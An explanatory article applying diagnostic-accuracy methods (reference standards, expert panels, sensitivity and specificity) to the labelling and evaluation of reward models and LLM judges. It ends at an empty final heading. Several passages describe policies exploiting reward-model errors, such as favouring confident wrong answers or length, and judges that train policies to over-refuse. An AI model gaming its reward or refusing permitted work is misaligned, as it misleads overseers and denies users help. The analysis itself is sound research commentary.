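# Reference standards from diagnostic medicine as designs for reward model labels

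## What is a reference standard, and what corresponds to it when a reward model is trained?

A reference standard is the procedure a study uses to decide whether a case has the condition that a test should detect. The term comes from diagnostic medicine. Researchers who want to know how often a new blood test finds heart failure need another way to determine which patients have it, and every accuracy figure they publish depends on that method. Sometimes a biopsy or an operation can confirm the diagnosis. Often nothing can, so the researchers ask a group of doctors to read each patient's file and decide.

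AI developers do something similar when they build a reward model, which scores another model's responses so that training can push that model towards higher scores. The reward model learns from labels, usually people's judgements about which of two responses is better, and developers check it against more labels of the same kind. They have to decide how many people judge each response, whether those people confer, what happens when they disagree, and whether a later check, such as running the code in a response, should overrule them. Medical researchers have faced the same choices for decades and have measured some of the errors that result from each. Few studies test whether those findings hold for reward labels, so applying them there often relies on inference.

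### The terms of an accuracy study

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of test accuracy, defines the index test as the test under evaluation and the target condition as the disease or condition that it should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present. A gold standard would be a reference standard without errors, which most studies don't have.

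*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives examples from emergency medicine. For a suspected broken elbow, the index test can be whether the patient can straighten the arm, and the reference standard is an X-ray. For whooping cough, the index test is a genetic test for the bacterium, and the reference standard is a bacterial culture. For acute heart failure, the index test is the blood level of B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), and the reference standard is the consensus of two cardiologists who review the patient's records. The term "reference standard" therefore covers both an image of the bone and the opinions of two people.

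Researchers can seldom establish the target condition with certainty. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* points out that they therefore actually measure how well the index test agrees with the reference standard.

Two proportions describe the agreement. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the target condition that test positive, and specificity is the share of cases without it that test negative.

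### One table, worked through

The arithmetic is the same in both fields, so a table from AI evaluation can illustrate both. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two candidate judges for flagging responses that break safety rules. A judge here is the classifier that does the flagging, typically a language model. The paper tests each judge on a "golden set" of 1,000 responses with trusted labels, 83 of them violations. These are the results for one judge.

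| | Reference label: violation | Reference label: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the response | 63 (true positives) | 133 (false positives) | 196 |
| Judge passes the response | 20 (false negatives) | 784 (true negatives) | 804 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity come from the columns. The judge flagged 63 of 83 violations, a sensitivity of 76%, and passed 784 of 917 harmless responses, a specificity of 85%. Prevalence, the share of cases that have the target condition, is 83 in 1,000, or 8.3%. Predictive values come from the rows. Of the 196 responses that the judge flagged, 63 were violations, so the positive predictive value (which machine-learning researchers call precision) is 32%. Of the 804 that it passed, 784 were harmless, a negative predictive value of 97.5%. An evaluator who reported the share of flagged responses as the violation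 rate would get 19.6%, more than twice the true rate.

The low predictive value is due as much to the rarity of violations as to the judge. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 84% of flags would be right if the prevalence were 50%, and about 5% if it were 1%. A predictive value therefore means little when the investigators chose the mix of cases themselves. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of spinal epidural abscess, an infection near the spinal cord, that compared 63 patients who had the disease with 126 controls. Five of the patients and one of the controls had all three classic symptoms, and the study reported a positive predictive value of 83%. That figure holds only where a third of patients with spine pain have an abscess. If one in a hundred did, the predictive value would be about 9% with the same sensitivity and specificity. Builders of golden sets have the same problem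 when they add extra violations to have enough to count.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the test gets right, misleads in a different way. The judge in the table is right 84.7% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right 91.7% of the time.

Sensitivity and specificity do not depend arithmetically on prevalence, but Bossuyt and colleagues stress that they still vary with the setting, how patients present and how the reference standard is defined. In the BNP study, the 842 patients without acute heart failure included 72 with chronic heart trouble whose breathlessness had another cause. These patients had raised BNP levels, which made acute heart failure harder for the blood test to rule out. The specificity was 76% with them in the sample, and Kohn and colleagues calculate that the same test would have had a specificity of about 82% without them.

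### When the reference standard is a panel

When no single test can serve as the reference standard, researchers often convene a panel of experts. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the passage between the ear and the throat, used six specialists in two panels of three. The investigators gave each panel a share of the patients, with a similar mix of clinic diagnoses, and gave 20 patients to both panels to check whether they agreed. The experts saw a summary slide of each patient's history, examination and hearing results, but not the results of the index tests (the tests being evaluated), except for one that clinics already use routinely. The investigators withheld the other results to avoid incorporation bias, in which a test's results influence the diagnosis used to judge that test.

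These steps vary between studies. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, searched PubMed for the decade from June 2012 and found 318 studies that used an expert panel as the reference standard. They sorted the panels into four types by whether the experts first judged alone and what happened when they disagreed.

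| Panel type | Procedure | Share of the 318 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each expert judges without conferring, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines the judgements | 33% |
| Consensus | The experts discuss every case and try to agree | 27% |
| Staged | Each expert judges alone, and the panel discusses only the cases on which they differ | 11% |
| Tiebreaker | Each expert judges alone, and another expert decides the cases on which they differ | 8% |
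| Unclear or not reported | | 21% |

The staged and tiebreaker types are both forms of adjudication, a further step that settles disagreements among the first judgements. All four types have counterparts in data labelling. For example, three crowd workers who decide a label by majority vote are an independent panel, and a senior reviewer who rules on split votes is a tiebreaker.

The panels were small, with a median of three experts. Across all 318 studies, 25% used two experts or fewer per case, 48% used three or four, about 13% used five or more, and 13% gave no number. (The review's abstract reports 29%, 55% and 16% because it excludes the studies that gave no number.) Most panels (63%) drew on a single kind of expertise. Independent panels often had only two members and no stated rule for resolving disagreements, even though two people who disagree cannot form a majority. Only 5% of the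 studies asked experts how certain they were.

In a fifth of these published studies, a reader cannot tell how the panel reached its diagnoses. Kellerhuis and colleagues searched only one database, so a wider search could change the shares, but an earlier review found the same problems. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) examined 81 studies published up to May 2012. Of these, 83% left out at least one critical piece of information about the panel, and 69% described the decision process incompletely. Among the studies that gave a panel size, three quarters had panels of two or three members. The studies used 17 different combinations of first assessment, decision method and handling of disagreement. Reporting did not improve over the years covered, even after the first version of the STARD checklist appeared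 in 2003.

Bertens and colleagues also found that "consensus diagnosis" was ambiguous. Sometimes it meant that the experts had discussed a case until they agreed, and sometimes only that more than one expert was involved. A phrase such as "consensus label" in an AI paper can be ambiguous in the same way.

Both reviews count how often each type of panel was used, so neither shows which type gives the most accurate diagnoses. In the older sample, 51 panels decided together and 17 combined individual votes. Independent panels were the most common in the newer sample, but the reviews had different entry criteria, so the change may not reflect a trend. Kellerhuis and colleagues list even the effect of panel size on accuracy as an open problem.

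### How developers build a reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's InstructGPT models in three steps, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first trained a language model on demonstrations that people had written. They then collected comparisons between model responses and trained a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, they trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

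About 40 contractors produced the labels by ranking four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair records which of two responses ranked higher. The dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

To turn pairs into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default for this purpose. The reward model assigns each response y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y). The probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B then depends on the difference between the two numbers:

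P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two gives 88% and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the model already scores the winner two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below, in which case training pushes the two scores strongly toward the opposite order. When many people judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer A, the best-fitting lead for A is log(p / (1 − p)). If three in four prefer A, that lead is about 1.1 points.

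The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change its output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model a proxy trained from comparisons and warns against treating it as an absolute measuring device. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the formula's limitations that it does not allow ties and that it reduces every aspect of quality to one number.

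Developers can instead collect pointwise labels, in which a person judges one response on its own, for example as correct or incorrect, safe or unsafe, or four out of seven. A reward model trained on yes-or-no labels can directly estimate the probability that a response deserves a yes. Its score is then meaningful for a single response, as a blood level is for a single patient.

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. For each response the policy therefore earned

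r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They added it to limit over-optimisation, the tendency of a policy to find responses that the reward model likes better than people do.

### Judges and verifiers

According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), preference labels now usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge, and developers also use LLM judges to grade finished models. When a task has a checkable result, developers can instead reward the policy if its output passes a verifier, such as a suite of software tests or a program that compares final answers. These are called verifiable rewards. Both verifiers and LLM judges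 make mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) cites non-trivial rates of false positives and false negatives for LLM judges, and adds that most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or adjust it with rules of thumb. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes a similar criticism of uncorrected judge scores. Both papers are giving a general impression of the field, not a count.

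### Which role falls to whom

AI developers do something similar to a diagnostic accuracy study when they check how well a reward model predicts human labels, or whether a cheap labeller (either an LLM judge or a crowd worker) can replace a more expensive one.

| Role | Diagnostic study | Reward model against human labels | LLM judge or crowd rater against a costlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A patient short of breath | A prompt with two responses, or with one | A prompt with one response, or with two |
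| Target condition | Acute heart failure | One response is better than the other, or a single response is acceptable | The response is correct, or breaks a rule |
| Index test | BNP level in the blood | The reward model's score | The judge's or rater's verdict |
| Reference standard | Consensus of two cardiologists | Human labels held back from training | An expert's label, a panel's decision or an executed check |
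| Example of a result | Specificity of 76%, reported by Kohn and colleagues | 69.6% of preferences predicted correctly, from Ouyang and colleagues | Sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 85%, from Collot and colleagues |

The crowd worker's label has a different role in each of the last two columns. Developers treat it as the truth when they test a reward model, but as a test result that may be wrong when they compare crowd workers with specialists. A reward model can therefore do well against labels that would do badly against a better standard, and developers could not tell this from its accuracy figure.

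Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models matched the preferences of labellers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time, the figure given in the table, and those of labellers in the training set 72.4% of the time. The training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If they behaved like random draws from one pool, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single labeller between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if all the disagreement is on evenly split pairs, and the higher one if it is spread equally over all pairs. This range is inferred from the agreement rate, not measured in the study. It suggests that a good part of the models' apparent error rate of nearly a third is disagreement among the people they learned from.

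Researchers already use statistics from medicine to evaluate a cheap labeller against a more expensive one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the LLM judge as an index test. It defines sensitivity as the probability that the judge accepts a response that humans call correct, and specificity as the probability that it rejects one that humans call incorrect. It then applies a correction formula that epidemiologists devised for screening tests in 1978. A footnote assumes that the human labellers don't disagree, or that some predefined protocol has resolved their disagreements. This is reasonable for a paper about statistics, but such a protocol is what Kellerhuis and colleagues tried to reconstruct in their review of 318 studies, and any errors it leaves in the human labels carry over into the estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

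A human reference label may not exist at all. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of two human evaluators per study, with a lower quartile of zero, so at least a quarter of the studies had no human check on the judge. Among studies that did use human evaluators, the median was three, the same as in the medical panels. The review rates validation most highly when experts produce or annotate the reference outputs and researchers compare the judge's scores with them. It rates validation lower when experts score the same outputs as the judge or review a sample afterwards, because researchers then cannot distinguish a difficult task from an unreliable judge.

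### Single responses have two error rates, pairs have one

For pointwise labels, the medical measures apply without adjustment. The target condition is "correct" or "violation", and a response either has it or lacks it. The judge can miss the condition when it is present or report it when it is absent, and these errors often have different consequences. A safety judge that misses violations lets harm through, while one that flags harmless responses trains a policy to refuse too much.

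A preference pair has no such structure. Suppose that a developer shows the two responses in random order and treats "the first is better" as the positive result. Sensitivity is then how often the judge picks the first response when it is better, and specificity is how often it picks the second when that one is better. But the order is arbitrary, and swapping the responses turns every positive case into a negative one. A reward model that scores each response separately does not receive the order as input, so its sensitivity and specificity can differ only by chance, and a single error rate is enough to describe both. This is why Collot and colleagues accept plain accuracy for pairwise judges, whose labels are balanced by construction, although they argue against it for pointwise judges.

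The two rates can differ for an LLM judge that reads both responses together. If the judge is right in 80% of the pairs whose first response is better and in 70% of the others, its accuracy is 75%, and the ten-point gap measures its bias toward the first response rather than the quality of either one.

Developers can define a meaningful positive class for a pair of responses by using something other than position. For example, the target condition could be "the longer response is better". A judge with high sensitivity and low specificity for that condition over-rewards length, which would not be visible in overall accuracy. The same method works when one response comes from a new model and the other from an old one. This extends the medical logic but is not an established practice, and it requires enough pairs of each kind to estimate both sensitivity and specificity.

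Measuring a reward model's sensitivity and specificity on single responses requires a cut-off, such as the 100 picograms per millilitre in the BNP study. Bradley-Terry training on pairs doesn't provide one, because it determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Using such a model to accept or reject single responses therefore requires setting the cut-off with pointwise labels, and the model combined with that cut-off is a new index test that has to be evaluated.

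### Where the analogy weakens

In a typical diagnostic study the test exists before the reference labels do. The panel can misjudge a patient and so distort the reported accuracy of the BNP test, but the chemistry of the test stays as it was. Reward labels grade the reward model and also make it, so that their errors become part of the instrument. (Medicine is moving in this direction too: in 31% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the index test was a software tool, which may itself have learned from labels.)

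How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Suppose one response in each pair is clearly better, and labellers choose the wrong one at random a fifth of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting lead for the better response is log(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.4 points. The random errors shrink the lead but leave the order right. Now suppose that on some kind of question, 60% of labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The best-fitting lead is then 0.4 points in favour of the wrong answer, and more labels from the same people will only reinforce the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives length as another hazard, since longer responses tend to get higher scores. Held-out labels from the same labellers would not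 expose either fault, because those labels share it and the reward model scores better for reproducing it.

The policy has no counterpart in a clinic, because training changes it to produce high scores, whereas a patient's heart does not change to produce a reassuring blood test. Training reinforces high-scoring responses equally, whether they are better or merely resemble what the labellers over-reward. An error that affects one response in a hundred when developers measure the reward model can therefore become common as the policy learns to produce responses that trigger it. The drift penalty in the InstructGPT recipe limits this process but does not correct the labels.

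A reward model's measured accuracy also goes out of date as the policy changes. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparisons from models trained only on demonstrations, and a smaller part from policies already trained against a reward model. As training continues, the responses to be scored look less and less like those used to test the reward model. In the BNP study, 72 difficult patients among 842 were enough to change specificity by about six points. The mix of patients there depended on who happened to come to the hospital, whereas optimisation against a reward model favours the responses that the reward model scores too highly. It is a fairly safe inference that this selection hurts accuracy more than an ordinary change of setting would.

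The last difficulty is whether there is a target condition at all. A patient has an infection or does not, whatever the panel thinks. There is a comparable fact about whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code works. But there may be none about which of two poems is better or what tone suits a letter of condolence, and two reasonable annotators can disagree without either being wrong. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) models this by giving each annotator their own implicit reward function. On that view, a split vote carries information about the population, and it would be a mistake to call the minority's labels errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling comparisons from many evaluators yields a score that reflects who took part, which pairs they saw and how the loss function weighted their answers, rather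 than a neutral human preference. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, describing their models as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

Psychiatrists have long diagnosed conditions that no laboratory test can confirm. Panels in psychiatry, which supplied more than a third of the studies in the 2013 review, still produce usable diagnoses because they apply stated criteria. Developers can similarly ask a narrower question. Since "Which response is better?" may have no answer, they can ask "Which response would most adult users of this product prefer?" That question does have an answer, which a panel of labellers can estimate well or badly. A representative sample of those users is then more important to the reference standard than experts are.

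## How good are majority-vote labels, and what is lost when disagreements are discarded?

There is a fact about whether most users would prefer a response, but one labeller's opinion is weak evidence of it. The usual remedy is an independent panel that decides by majority vote. How much this improves on a single person's label depends on how often each panel member is right and whether the members tend to make the same mistakes.

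### What a vote adds

Suppose three raters are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.75³, or 42.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, which is also 42.2%. The majority is therefore right 84.4% of the time, and a majority of five such raters is right 89.6% of the time. If the raters always make the same mistakes, the extra labels only repeat the first, and the majority is still right 75% of the time.

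| Each rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, the accuracy of their majority vote rises toward 100% as the panel grows. When each voter's accuracy is below one half, as in the first row, adding voters makes the majority vote less accurate.

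An average can hide pairs on which raters are right only about half the time or less. If raters are right 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 55% on the other half, their average is 75%, but a majority of three is right only 78% of the time. Voting raises accuracy to 99% on the first half but only to 57% on the second.

### Flaws that most people miss

Some flaws are hard to spot, such as an invented citation or a bug that appears only with unusual inputs. Suppose each rater independently notices such a flaw 40% of the time. At least two of three raters notice it with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%, so a majority vote misses more of these flaws than a single rater. Rejecting a response when any of the three raters objects would catch 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of them.

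The any-of-three rule also rejects more sound responses, because one mistaken objection is enough. If each rater wrongly objects to 10% of sound responses, the rule rejects 27% of them, while a majority vote rejects 3%. Among 1,000 responses, 100 of them flawed, the any-of-three rule would catch 78 flawed responses and reject 244 sound ones, while a majority vote would catch 35 and reject 25. Medical researchers face the same problem with composite reference standards, which combine several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. *Concerns about composite reference standards* shows that adding tests to such a rule can make it less accurate, and that the resulting estimates vary with disease prevalence.

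### Weighting raters by their error rates

Majority voting gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates each rater's error rates from the votes, without any trusted labels. For a yes-or-no question such as "does this response have a flaw?", the usual procedure has four steps.

1. Give every response a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
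2. Treat those labels as true, and calculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity against them, along with the share of responses that have a flaw.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each response has a flaw, given who objected to it and who did not.
4. Recalculate the error rates with those probabilities in place of the provisional labels, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

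The third step applies Bayes' rule. If π is the share of responses with a flaw, the odds that a particular response has one start at π / (1 − π). Each rater who objects multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and each rater who does not object multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

Suppose that half of all responses have a flaw, that one rater has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and that two others have 60% for both. If the first rater objects to a response and the other two pass it, the odds of a flaw are 1 × 9 × (0.4 / 0.6)², or 4 to 1. A majority vote would pass this response even though the probability that it has a flaw is 80%.

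We can also use the model to calculate how much a single objection should count. Suppose a fifth of responses have a flaw, and each of three raters notices 40% of flaws. If each rater wrongly objects to 2% of sound responses, a response with exactly one objection has a 65% chance of being flawed, so one objection is enough to reject it. If each rater wrongly objects to 10%, the chance is 31%, and rejection takes two objections.

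These estimates require at least three raters and enough labels from each. With two raters, the model has five unknowns (two error rates for each rater and the share of responses with flaws), but the possible combinations of votes supply only three independent frequencies. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. Ten labels from a crowd worker give little information about that worker's error rates.

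*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares Dawid-Skene with GLAD, a simpler model that gives each rater one ability score and each item one difficulty score. GLAD assumes that a rater's errors are symmetric, which is natural for preference pairs shown in random order. Dawid-Skene suits pointwise labels better, because misses and false alarms occur at different rates there, but it assumes that every response belongs to a definite class. *AGORA* (2026) shows that Dawid-Skene is misspecified when quality is a matter of degree, and that adding more items does not guarantee that it will outperform a plain average of the ratings in that case.

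### Raters who make the same mistakes

Dawid-Skene estimates raters' accuracy from how well they agree, assuming that their errors are independent given the true label. This assumption fails when raters share a misconception. Because they agree on the same wrong labels, the model overestimates their accuracy and gives too little weight to the one rater who noticed a flaw the others missed.

The votes alone may not reveal whether raters share errors. When three independent raters who are each right 75% of the time all agree, they are right 96% of the time. If they share all their errors, they are right only 75% of the time when they agree. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that vote entropy, a measure of disagreement within a panel of LLM judges, is zero for every unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong.

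LLM judges often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. In a simulation of judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

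Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation between two judges' errors of φ = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%. Dawid-Skene scored 70.7% on the same data, slightly below the plain vote, and its largest gain on any of four datasets was 0.8 points.

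Some of these errors may not be mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items and the models may share a reading of the task that differs from the human majority's. But this cannot fully explain them, because the panel was also equivalent to only two independent votes on preference pairs with fixed correct answers. On those pairs, the panel's majority scored 92.7% and the best single judge scored 95.5%. Human labels were more independent, with ten equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, although Kohli estimated this from pooled labels without tracking individual annotators. Errors are probably shared most when a policy is rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers, because every vote then comes from one model.

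Members of a medical panel can make the same errors because they see the same evidence. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated experts who estimate the probability of disease from the results of four imperfect tests. On average, panels of two, three and ten experts gave equally inaccurate estimates of the index test's performance, but giving the panels more accurate tests reduced the error. If this simulated result carries over to reward model labels, letting labellers run the code or open the cited source may improve labels more than hiring additional labellers.

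Trusted labels can show how reliable a panel of LLM judges is. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that when these labels are limited, calibrating the whole panel usually works better than keeping only the most accurate judges. Calibration can establish that a unanimous verdict is right 91% of the time, but it can't identify which unanimous verdicts are wrong.

### When experts and crowd workers reach different majorities

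A panel's agreement can also depend on who is on it. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, because these pairs need no tie-breaking rule. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting those that only one group called a tie. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

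Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous pairs tend to be easier. The figure for the full dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how split votes are resolved. The two experts disagreed on half of all pairs.

Chance alone could produce this many reversals. If all four raters had the same tastes and each independently picked the better response about 82% of the time, the two groups would still pick opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where both groups were unanimous. This calculation ignores ties and differences in difficulty, but it shows that the reversal rate alone does not prove that experts and crowd workers want different things. Randomly shuffling the four raters between the groups and checking whether reversals become less common would be a good test for a real difference.

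Despite the reversals, expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in the same order. A ranking averages thousands of labels, so reversals that favour different models can cancel out. But the unchanged order was partly luck. Changing the group of labellers moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and Jha estimates that any two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places. Only one of the five gaps between neighbouring models was larger than that, and the two models with the smallest gap, 0.8 points, had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha resampled the pairs at random, the expert and crowd rankings differed 28% of the time. Jha calculates that the same shifts would have an 86% chance of reordering a ranking of ten evenly spaced models, and would almost certainly reorder a ranking of twenty.

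A reward model learns from each labelled pair, so Jha conjectures that it gets less of this protection. The paper does not train a reward model, but an example shows how this could happen. Suppose crowd workers prefer confident medical answers and cautious legal ones, while experts prefer the opposite. A model that is equally confident on both topics could have the same win rate with either group. But a reward model can learn that the preferred tone depends on the topic, so one trained on crowd labels would reward confident medical answers, and a policy trained against it would become more confident about medicine. The conjecture is more plausible for consistent differences like this than for random reversals, which partly cancel across similar pairs during training.

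Jha found that three LLM judges agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. A claim that a judge agrees with humans 80% of the time therefore depends partly on which humans the developers hired.

### How preference datasets remove disagreement

Many developers take the majority label and also remove dissenting labels or drop disputed pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. The annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, or marked both responses as invalid.

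The team discarded any pair that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores that agreed most closely and excluded the pair if even those differed by more than two points. They averaged the three scores, rounded the result, and counted a zero as a tie. They published the ties but did not use them to train reward models.

Suppose five annotators score a pair of responses −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, where negative scores favor the first response and positive scores favor the second. Only the three closest scores, 2, 2 and 3, are kept, so the final label favors the second response and doesn't record that two annotators preferred the first. If three annotators give −1, 1 and 1, the average rounds to zero and the pair is excluded from reward-model training, even though two of the three preferred the second response.

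Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, and attribute part of this high agreement to their filtering. The figure describes the labels that remained after filtering, and a new group of annotators would probably agree less. Reward models trained on the data scored about ten points higher than the best earlier results on two benchmarks. This improvement is evidence for the dataset as a whole, but not for any single step in its preparation.

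Other projects filter in similar ways. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model that scores generated images, collected 9 to 19 judgements for each pair in most of its data and trained only on pairs with annotator confidence above 95%. Such filters can remove a large share of the data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the winner on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, even after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

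### Testing without the difficult cases

Medical researchers keep difficult cases in an accuracy study because leaving them out can make a test look more accurate than it is. Kohn and colleagues compare studies in which emergency doctors used bedside ultrasound to look for clots in deep veins, with an ultrasound scan by radiologists as the reference standard. Two studies with 146 patients in total reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients, kept the ambiguous scans and made the operator call each one positive or negative. It reported a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%.

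The first two studies enrolled patients when it was convenient and may have left out ambiguous scans. Kohn and colleagues assume they did, and suggest this could explain the gap. Doctors are most likely to misdiagnose patients with ambiguous scans, so leaving those patients out makes both figures look better. Kohn and colleagues advise researchers to report ambiguous results as a third category alongside positive and negative, separately for patients with and without the disease.

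Their advice concerns ambiguous results on the index test. Applying it to cases on which the reference panel disagrees is an inference, but the same problem arises if the cases people find difficult are also difficult for the test. In that case, a developer who drops disputed pairs before testing a reward model reports its accuracy only on the easier pairs.

AI developers have measured a gap of this kind. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how developers improved a social chat model over 15 versions, describes an experiment on pairs from user traffic that three people labelled separately. The developers trained reward models in three ways and tested each on two sets of labels. One set had a randomly chosen label for each pair, and the other had only pairs on which all three people agreed. The table gives the percentage of preferences that the models predicted correctly.

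| Training labels | Pointwise model, random label | Pointwise model, unanimous pairs | Pairwise model, random label | Pairwise model, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None from this experiment | 59.0 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| One random label for each pair | 60.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 72.5 |

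The trained models scored 59% to 62% on the random labels and 71% to 73% on the unanimous pairs. The scores differ partly because the unanimous pairs are easier, and partly because no model can predict which of three disagreeing annotators will supply the random label. Neither figure is therefore the models' true accuracy.

*CharacterFlywheel* uses the results to argue for testing on unanimous pairs, where training improved accuracy by about four to six points, compared with at most 2.4 points on the random labels. This is a good reason to use unanimous pairs for comparing reward models, but developers still need the split pairs to learn how well a model will do on everything users ask. They can report results for unanimous and split pairs separately, with the number of each, much as Kohn and colleagues recommend for ambiguous scans.

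### Training without them

Dropping disputed pairs is easier to defend in training, because a reward model can learn a useful ranking from data that doesn't represent every case. In the *CharacterFlywheel* experiment, dropping them made almost no difference, with the three kinds of training data giving results within 0.8 points of one another on unanimous test pairs.

That result also weakens the case for paying for three labels on every training pair. One randomly chosen label worked about as well as a filter that needed all three, so the same budget might be better spent labelling three times as many pairs once each. The labels in *CharacterFlywheel* concern how engaging a reply is, and the paper warns that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

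The experiment measured only whether the reward model put the two responses in the right order. Filtering also changes the size of the gap between their scores. Suppose 75% of labellers prefer response A. If a developer trains on individual labels, the best-fitting gap under the Bradley-Terry formula is 1.1 points in A's favour. With majority labels from three people, it is 1.7 points. If the developer keeps only unanimous votes, 96% of the remaining labels favour A and the gap grows to 3.3 points, three times the original, although people's preferences have not changed. With the same drift penalty, larger gaps move the policy further from its starting model.

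Discarding disputed pairs can also leave a reward model with little training on an entire topic. If annotators disagree mainly on political questions or on when to refuse a request, few pairs on those topics will remain. The policy will still receive those questions, and the reward model will score its answers using what it learned from other topics. Dropping disputed pairs is therefore reasonable when the disputes are scattered at random across topics, but risky when they cluster in a few. Developers can check for clustering by comparing the topics of the dropped and kept pairs.

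### The cost of forcing a yes or no

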